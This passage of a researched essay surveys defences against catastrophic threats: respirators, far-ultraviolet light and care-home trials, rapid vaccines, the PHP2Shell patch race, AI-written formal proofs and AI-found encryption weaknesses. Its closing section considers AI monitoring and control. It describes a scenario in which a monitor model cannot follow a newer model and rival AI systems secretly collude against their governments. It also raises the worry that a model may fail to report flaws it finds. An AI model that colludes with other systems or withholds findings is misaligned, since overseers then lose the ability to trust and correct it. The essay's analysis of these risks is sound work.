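Protection for essential workers has to be very good if the disease is as contagious as measles. Esvelt calculated that someone in a small room with a measles patient could be exposed to up to 10,000 infectious units. A powered respirator, which blows filtered air into a mask, would reduce this to between one and six. A mask that let through a tenth of the particles would reduce it only to 1,000.

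ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis that similarly concluded that disposable N95 masks would not keep indoor workers safe from a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. Workers would need better protection, such as an elastomeric respirator, which has a flexible facepiece that seals against the skin and replaceable filters.

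An elastomeric respirator costs $20 to $40, compared with about $1 for an N95, but lasts thousands of shifts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. A worker who would otherwise use a new N95 every shift recovers the cost in less than two months. If two people both wore respirators that let through one particle in 100, only one in 10,000 would pass between them. In practice far more may get through, because many models have a valve that releases the wearer's breath unfiltered.

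*The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, July 2024) proposed a national stock of respirators for American essential workers. It suggested starting with 200,000 for about $10 million, which would equip roughly one in 170 of the workers Esvelt had in mind. The following April, the Center for Health Security (2025) noted that the government's emergency stockpile still consisted mostly of foreign-made disposable masks, and that manufacturers can take months to increase supplies.

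Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has a more ambitious plan that also relies on respirators and cleaner buildings. In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he discussed his team's view that the plan could at least halve the risk from the worst biological catastrophes. The estimate is a judgement, since nobody can test the plan against such an event.

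### Clean air in the laboratory and in care homes

Masks work only if people wear them, whereas cleaner indoor air protects everyone in the room, including people who do not know there is an outbreak. It is one of the defences that Vitalik Buterin favours in his d/acc programme.

The most promising new method is far-ultraviolet light, at wavelengths of about 200 to 230 nanometres. It damages viruses and bacteria, but proteins absorb it so strongly that it barely gets through the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears over the eye. Far-ultraviolet lamps can therefore shine on occupied parts of a room, whereas conventional germicidal lamps, at 254 nanometres, have to point at the ceiling or sit inside a duct.

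Engineers compare such devices by equivalent air changes per hour. A lamp provides ten if it removes as many live microbes as replacing all the air in the room ten times an hour. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which far-ultraviolet lamps provided 35 against airborne bacteria while staying within the strictest exposure limit. In a room with three ordinary air changes an hour, adding 35 would reduce live microbes to about 3/38, or 8 per cent, of their level without the lamps.

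This calculation assumes that the air is well mixed. At 35 air changes an hour, the lamps need more than a minute to halve the number of live microbes, but breath can travel between two people in conversation within seconds. Esvelt suggested lights that become much brighter when someone speaks or coughs. In 2022 that would have required light-emitting diodes about fifty times as efficient as those available.

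#### The trials

Care homes are a good place to test clean air because residents spend nearly all their time indoors and often become seriously ill. Results there have so far been much weaker than those from laboratories.

The largest trial tested portable HEPA filters in 91 English care homes with 1,158 residents between 2021 and 2024. Researchers randomly chose which homes received filters for a winter. They found no difference in respiratory infections, antibiotic prescriptions, hospital admissions or staff sickness, according to the University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes*, published in July 2026. Joseph Allen, an air quality scientist at Harvard, objected in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* that it was unclear how often the filters were running. The university reported high compliance, but nobody measured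 the air. The filters may have failed to clean it, or residents may have caught infections in other ways, such as by touch.

*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of conventional ultraviolet devices in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. Matched parts of each home alternated between having the devices on and off over 110 weeks. Infections were 9 per cent less frequent with the devices on, but the plausible range ran from 23 per cent fewer to 9 per cent more. The researchers added a different analysis because the study ran longer than planned. It found 12 per cent fewer infections a week, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

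The Danish study *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) followed 635 residents of 12 homes for six months. One home had far-ultraviolet lamps in its common rooms, another had them in residents' rooms as well, and ten had none. After adjustment for age, infections treated in hospital were 88 per cent less frequent in the home with lamps only in common rooms than in the homes without lamps. In the home with more lamps, they were only 31 per cent less frequent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

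The result was worse with more light, which should not have happened if the light caused the 88 per cent reduction. The researchers did not choose the homes at random, and the home with the best result also cleaned its common rooms every day, more often than most of the others. At least one author was affiliated with the company that made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

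Better trials are under way. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a trial of 848 conventional ultraviolet devices in 12 French nursing homes. Some of the devices contain a hidden filter that blocks the light, so staff and residents cannot tell which ones work. The trial's last winter of data collection was due to end in April 2026. *Far-UVC Light Devices in Long-term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections* describes a Canadian trial comparing far-ultraviolet lamps with placebo lamps.

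Even if the 12 per cent reduction in Australia is real and applies to transmission in general, it would lower an R of 3 only to about 2.6. Care homes may be an unusually hard case, because staff touch the residents and carry infections between rooms. Lerner and colleagues cite a university outbreak of tuberculosis, which spreads almost entirely through the air, where raising ventilation to 14 or 15 air changes an hour coincided with a 97 per cent fall in infections among close contacts. They also cite a model of measles in schools whose pupils had no immunity. Better filters, more ventilation and powerful portable air cleaners together still left pupils with 30 times the risk they would have had if vaccinated.

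The American government is spending $150 million on new technology for clean indoor air, according to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026).

#### Safety and ozone

There is good evidence that far-ultraviolet light is safe in the short term, but little evidence on long-term exposure. Hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no tumours or obvious skin damage after 66 weeks of strong exposure, but another study found slight skin damage in mice after eight weeks at a much lower dose. The only long-term human study that Lerner and colleagues found followed six eye doctors for a year, and they were exposed for an average of less than seven hours a week.

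Expert bodies disagree about how much germicidal light is safe. One international commission limits exposure to 23 millijoules per square centimetre over eight hours. An American organisation of industrial hygienists allows 160 for the eyes and 480 for the skin. A higher limit permits brighter light, which kills microbes faster.

Far-ultraviolet light also turns some of the oxygen in the air into ozone, which irritates the lungs. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, measured this in a small, poorly ventilated conference room. Four powerful lamps raised ozone by 5 to 10 parts per billion. One weaker lamp, as the manufacturer recommends for that space, caused no significant rise. However, the room's average ozone level went from 3.4 parts per billion below the level in the lounge outside to 0.6 below, so the lamp may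 have had a small effect.

In *The Impact of UVC Light on Indoor Air Chemistry*, a 2025 modelling study, ozone in a simulated kitchen was 11 times as high under far-ultraviolet light as under ordinary bulbs. Ozone also reacts with skin oils and scented cleaning products to form other pollutants. Ventilation and carbon filters reduce both the ozone and these pollutants, at extra cost. Until the long-term questions are answered, Lerner and colleagues recommend conventional ultraviolet lamps that shine only across the upper part of a room, along with portable air cleaners.

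### Vaccines within 100 days

In 2021 the G7 countries adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. In the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain authorised its first vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published.

Esvelt argued that even 100 days would be too slow. The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected about a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans in the 100 days after scientists first sequenced it. Designing a vaccine can take as little as a day, so most of the delay comes from testing, manufacture and distribution.

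Some vaccine work can happen before an outbreak. When Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, on 30 January 2025, a vaccine trial began four days later because scientists already knew the virus and the country already had doses of a candidate vaccine. The outbreak was too small to show how well the vaccine worked. Scientists would not have this head start against an engineered pathogen from an unfamiliar family. Funding has also become less certain. In August 2025 the US health department ended 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the quickest type to design.

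Vaccines and general barriers are much more useful together. If each round of infection takes five days, a disease can go through 20 rounds in the 100 days before a vaccine arrives. With an R of 3, it would reach nearly everyone it could in that time. With an R of 1.2, 1,000 cases would grow to about 38,000, and most people could still benefit from the vaccine.

### Refuges

If every other barrier failed, some people might survive in a refuge that kept out infected people and contaminated air for as long as necessary. Isolation worked during the 1918 influenza pandemic, when the governor of American Samoa closed its harbour to infected ships and nobody there died of the disease. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where the authorities let an infected ship dock, influenza killed more than a fifth of the population.

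A refuge has to close before the infection arrives, so it is useless against a disease that spreads unnoticed unless people live in it permanently. The inhabitants would also need supplies and replacements, and each arrival could bring in the pathogen. If every change of crew had a 5 per cent chance of bringing it in, the chance of it entering at least once over 20 changes would be 64 per cent. In December 2021 COVID-19 infected about two thirds of the 25 people at a Belgian research station in Antarctica, although they had all tested negative and quarantined on the way.

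Refuges could hold only a tiny share of the world's population. Their purpose is to prevent extinction, and even that depends on the inhabitants being able to leave eventually. A virus that needs human hosts might die out while they waited, but an organism established in the soil could persist, and they would then need a vaccine, a treatment or a way to grow food indoors for generations.

### Who pays for idle equipment

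Most of this equipment does nothing useful in a normal year. The Federation of American Scientists reports that some stockpile owners have begun to get rid of masks and other gear bought in 2020, as it expires and the reason for paying to store it becomes less obvious. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a national stockpile large enough for a six-month worst case, with constant rotation so that nothing expires. Rotation works well for disposable masks, because hospitals use them every day and can take the oldest ones, but less well for elastomeric respirators, which last so long that hospitals need few replacements.

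Esvelt hoped that employers would pay for germicidal light, because infectious disease cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, or roughly $2,000 per worker. The lamps are still too expensive for most employers to recover the cost. In 2022 he estimated that far-ultraviolet lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for 1,000 square feet. An office of that size might hold seven people, whose illnesses would cost about $14,000 a year. The lamps would have to prevent at least 70 per cent of those losses to pay for themselves. If they prevented 12 per cent, the employer would avoid about $1,700 a year in losses.

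Governments have a better reason to pay, because they can count the benefit to everyone who depends on an essential worker. At $50 each, respirators for a tenth of the American population would cost about $1.7 billion, or $85 million a year if they lasted 20 years, plus storage. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a pandemic that would do $1 trillion of damage. A stockpile that reduced the damage by 1 per cent would then be worth $100 million a year on average.

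## Defending software, and using AI to defend against AI

People who defend software can often remove the weakness that an attack depends on. Many attacks on computers exploit a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner would not allow. Once somebody corrects the mistake, those attacks stop working. By contrast, a respirator keeps a pathogen out but leaves its wearer just as susceptible if exposed, and no repair can make a city's buildings immune to a nuclear explosion.

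A software repair, called a patch, is cheap to copy, so one patch can protect every computer that runs the program, whereas an interceptor can usually destroy only one missile. If a patch costs $1 million to write and test, and ten million computers install it, the cost is ten cents per computer. But every copy of the program contains the same flaw until its owner installs the patch, so one person who finds the flaw can put all ten million computers at risk.

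### The race to patch

Before a patch protects anyone, defenders have to find the flaw, agree on a fix, test it and persuade owners to install it. Publishing a patch alerts attackers to the flaw, so developers usually keep the details secret until the patch is ready, a period they call an embargo. When the embargo ends, owners have to install the patch before attackers learn to use the flaw.

Suppose the number of unpatched computers halves every h days. After t days, the share still exposed is

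exposed share = 2^(−t/h).

| Time attackers need | Exposed, if the number halves every day | Every 7 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 7 days | 0.8% | 50% | 85% |
| 30 days | practically none | 5% | 50% |

If owners halve the number of unpatched computers every week, 5 per cent are still exposed after 30 days. If AI lets attackers prepare in one day instead of 30, 91 per cent are still exposed when they are ready. To get back to 5 per cent, owners would have to halve the number every five and a half hours. Companies that install patches automatically might manage this. But some computers have no one maintaining them, so the last few per cent can stay exposed for years.

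### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, which could let an attacker run programs on a website's server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI called them one of the most serious security problems in recent memory and said that advanced AI had found them before attackers did.

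An ordinary security audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports why it was not fixed sooner, according to the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Some options would have broken existing websites, and others would have required changes to many third-party add-ons. Nobody yet knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP were busy. Work stopped and restarted for months, until AI companies reviewed the code in August 2026 and raised the alarm.

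The embargo was due to end at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but attackers tried to use the flaws before then. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's security team, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers. One decoy recorded an attempt on 17 October, and more followed in the early hours of 21 October, apparently from several different attackers. Amazon did not know how the first attacker had learned of the flaws, or whether any of the attempts would have worked against a real website.

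The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard, a company that supplies secure versions of open-source software, of breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks had justified shipping the patches early. Barnes (2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*) thought those reports did not hold up. A forum user who did not know about the restrictions had also accidentally revealed the news, according to Tom's Hardware (*Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*).

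Chainguard had to decide without knowing whether attackers already knew about the flaw. If they did, Lorenc's argument is sound, because secrecy would mainly stop owners from protecting themselves. If they didn't, an early patch for some customers could reveal the flaw before everyone else had a patch to install.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that limited access. Others could act quickly because they managed many sites at once. DreamHost, a web hosting company, had patched its entire network by the next day.

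The damage so far appears small. Attackers exploited the flaws on a researcher's decoy servers within days, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no large wave of attacks by late October. The security company Wiz saw only a limited number of attempts. In the most serious case, another security company, Dream, reported that an apparently Chinese campaign had used AI and taken control of 25 servers, some of them in a system linked to the US government.

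In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of attacks does not settle this, because owners may have patched in time or the flaws may have been hard to use. Steve Bagley, a computer scientist whose explanation Tsai mentions, thought attacks worked far less reliably on busy public websites than on isolated test machines. If so, a slower response might have done little harm, but most owners could not have known this on 21 October. The count may also be too low because, as Laracraft's *PHP2Shell* points out, owners cannot learn from installing a patch whether somebody got in beforehand.

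The history of the older flaw also weakens a common argument for defenders. In the earlier ten-flaw example, thorough searching by both sides left the attacker with only about a 10 per cent chance of having a usable flaw. That figure holds only if the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the defender fixes only a fraction f of them in time, each flaw is usable with probability q(1 − fq), where q is each side's chance of finding it. With q at 99 per cent and f at 80 per cent, the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw rises to about 90 per cent.

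AI that finds flaws faster than developers can fix them could leave a long list of known but unfixed flaws, any of which might leak. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security. Funding a few more specialists might have gotten the 2024 flaw fixed sooner than a better search tool would have.

### Machine-checked proofs

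Some researchers would rather prove that a program has no flaws of a given kind than keep rushing to patch them. Galois, a company that sells this service, argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI now makes such proofs cheap enough to use widely.

Developers usually look for flaws by testing. One method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs to see whether any make it crash, but it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, and a computer that tried a million a second would need 38 billion years to get through them. A proof covers every input at once because it is derived from the program's instructions, much as a mathematician can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even without trying every pair.

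These proofs used to take experts years. The team that verified seL4, a small operating system core, spent 20 person-years on it. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that the AI model Claude had produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026)). The work took a few weeks, in these steps:

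1. The researchers started from fuzzing tests that already existed for each library.
2. They turned each test into a precise statement about the compiled program, the version that a processor actually runs. It states that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement.
4. Rocq, a program that checks proofs, verified every step.

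EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239 tests that Claude turned into proofs in this way. The proofs are far too long for people to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. But nobody has to read them or trust Claude. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that a small, carefully verified checker rejects any invalid proof an AI model produces.

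The attempt to write proofs also led Claude to find and correct hundreds of flaws that earlier fuzzing had missed. The guarantee for the affected libraries covers only the corrected versions, so it doesn't protect owners who still run the old ones.

#### What the proofs leave out

Parnas had objected that SDI's programmers would need to guess what Soviet decoys looked like. A proof that covers every input up to a certain size doesn't require guessing which one an attacker will choose, but it does require an accurate model of the computer. Anthropic modeled a RISC-V processor, which is much less common in large computers than Intel's x86 design, with each program running alone as a single thread. OpenNET lists faults that can arise outside the model, including errors when several threads run at once, when a program loads other code as it starts, or when the hardware malfunctions.

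Other groups are extending the method. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model.

The proofs also apply only to the parts of a library that the tests use, and only to crashes and similar errors. A program can run smoothly while showing one customer another customer's bank statement. Programmers call such mistakes logic bugs, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. Both PHP flaws were memory errors, so a proof of this kind could in principle have ruled them out, but PHP loads add-ons while it runs, which Anthropic's model does not cover.

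To rule out logic bugs, somebody has to write down exactly what the program should do. That is fairly easy if a published standard exists. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression tool, follows the standard for its format. A harder case is libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved that libsignal has several security properties, including that an attacker who obtains today's keys cannot read past messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of checked proof. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of unproven definitions and processor model, and a mistake there could make a valid proof worthless.

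Reading 26,000 lines is much easier than reading 6.5 million, but it still takes expertise. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that AI has moved the difficulty from writing proofs to choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but says the label "formally verified" gives him little confidence by itself, because people use it for very different things. A buyer would need to ask what property the developers proved, and for which version and machine.

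### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A proof that a program carries out an encryption method correctly does not protect against weaknesses in the method. Encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse without a secret key. If someone finds a shortcut for reversing them, every program that uses the method becomes less secure, even if it has been proven correct.

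In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had found such weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company had made its discovery separately in the preceding months, while testing unreleased AI models. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no method, withheld their techniques and said the public faced no immediate threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

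The remedy is to replace the encryption method. The US standards agency, NIST, has already published "post-quantum" standards, which it chose to withstand future quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect them. But replacing encryption takes much longer than installing a patch, because both ends of every connection have to change and some old equipment cannot be updated. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their switch in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027.

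The companies said that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". The amount of time depends on how soon someone else finds the same weaknesses. If there is a 10 per cent chance each month that a hostile group does so, the chance that the weaknesses stay secret for the seven months until the end of June 2027 is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. For organisations that move more slowly and need three years, the chance is 2 per cent. The true monthly figure is unknown, but two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third could. The companies noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

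Even a complete switch cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored. If such a message must stay secret for ten years and an attacker learns to read it after three, seven years of secrecy are lost whatever its owner does now.

The announcement also had drawbacks. Every other laboratory learned from it that there was something to find, but defenders did not learn which of their systems were most urgent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint notice that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true if the danger is mainly to government secrets, but readers had to guess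 whether it was. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption was close.

The Rupture Brief also raised the concern that two companies and a few officials now privately know where the internet's encryption fails. The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it has some interest in weaknesses that other countries have not repaired. Keeping the discovery private helps the public only if those who know use the time to fix the problem. In this case the NSA urged owners to switch at once, which would remove the weakness for everyone who did.

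### Early access for defenders

AI companies could apply the same idea more widely by giving defenders a powerful model before anyone else. The evidence that this helps is encouraging but limited. The review of PHP in August led to patches before any known large attack. Claude's work on the 123 libraries corrected hundreds of flaws. Tolmach and Klaus describe an Anthropic engineer who gave a model a couple of short prompts and got 16 sets of corrections to the company's own software.

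These cases show that current models find real flaws, but not how many attacks early access prevented, because none includes a comparison with similar projects that lacked early access. AI companies, which have a commercial reason to publish successes, chose most of the examples.

The PHP case gives an idea of how long a head start defenders need. The alarm in August came seven to twelve weeks before the patches. If attackers had obtained an equally good model a month after the defenders, they could have found the flaws while the developers were still fixing them. Replacing encryption takes years, so a head start of a few months would cover only the fastest organisations. The proposals to pace AI development could help if defenders used the extra time to install repairs.

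Sharing access widely brings in more defenders but makes secrets harder to keep. If each organisation that knows about a flaw has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten organisations and 63 per cent with a hundred. Small open-source teams often need the help most because large companies depend on their code, but these teams may have nobody free to act on the flaws a model finds.

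### Whether good AI systems can stop bad ones

Some people extend the argument from software to AI in general. They expect AI systems with responsible owners to stop those that criminals or hostile governments use, and perhaps also systems that escape human control. The usual reasons are these:

- Governments and law-abiding companies own most of the world's computing power, so they can run more and better AI systems than attackers can.
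- A dangerous system would be outnumbered by others able to watch it and report it.
- AI systems can respond to an attack at the speed of the attack, which people cannot.

The argument also assumes that defending does not cost too much more than attacking, and that the defending systems do what their owners want.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, were optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that better tools for finding flaws have tended to favour defenders, who can search their own programs before releasing them. Vitalik Buterin, who proposed defensive acceleration, made a broader case for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was replying to *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objected that in the scenario the leading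 AI gains enormous powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argued that if AI improves so quickly, it should also help people clean the air, detect infections and secure their computers.

#### Resources and cost

A large advantage in computing power may not be enough, because defenders use most of it for other things. Suppose they own R times as much as the attackers and spend a share s of it on defence, while attackers spend all of theirs on attack. If the cost-exchange ratio, measured in computing power, is k, the defenders keep up only when

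R × s > k.

If the defenders have 20 times the attackers' computing power and spend 5 per cent of it on defence, R × s is 1. They then keep up only where defence takes no more resources than attack. Software may meet this condition, since one patch can protect millions of computers. An orbiting missile defence would not, because even on generous assumptions it would cost 50 times as much as the attack.

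#### Attacks with no timely counter

AI speeds up thinking more than it speeds up physical work, such as making and administering vaccines. A good AI system cannot call back a launched warhead or a released pathogen. Even in software, the PHP developers lost most of their time to disagreement and a shortage of staff.

Buterin's reply works best for defences that people install beforehand, such as air filters or formally verified software, because these don't require a fast reaction. It is weaker if governments wait for the threat to appear. It also depends on the defences working well outside the laboratory, and trials of clean air in care homes have so far given modest or uncertain results.

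#### Trusting the defenders

Adding more defending systems helps less if they share the same weaknesses. A thousand copies of one model will tend to miss the same attack, just as the layers of a missile shield can fail from one cause. Using models from different companies would help, although these are often trained on similar data.

*AI 2027* raises a more basic doubt about whether AI systems can be relied on to guard against each other. In the story, a company uses an older AI model to watch a newer one, but the older model cannot fully follow the newer one's reasoning. In one of its two endings, the American and Chinese systems, which are supposed to serve rival governments, secretly cooperate against both. The scenario is not evidence that this would happen, but it shows that outnumbering a dangerous system helps only if the other systems are willing to oppose it.

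A defending system also needs the power to change computers everywhere at machine speed, so its mistakes could spread as quickly as its repairs. This is a practical form of the autoimmune objection to Drexler's shield. The same power would make the system valuable to a thief. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened security around their most capable models after finding the cryptographic weaknesses, and they are adding safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

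Owners can avoid some of these problems by asking AI for work that something simpler can check, as Rocq checked Claude's proofs. Similarly, when Google DeepMind's team worked on the Signal code, its agents accepted a proof only after the checker had compared it with definitions that people had approved.

Many defensive tasks have no such check. Nobody can define suspicious network behaviour exactly, and a proof checker cannot detect whether a model has failed to report a flaw it found. Owners can plant known flaws and see whether the model reports them, but the results are weaker evidence of whether it would report unfamiliar kinds of flaw. They can also let the model propose changes and have a person decide whether to make them. This is safer, but defenders may not have time for approval during a fast attack.
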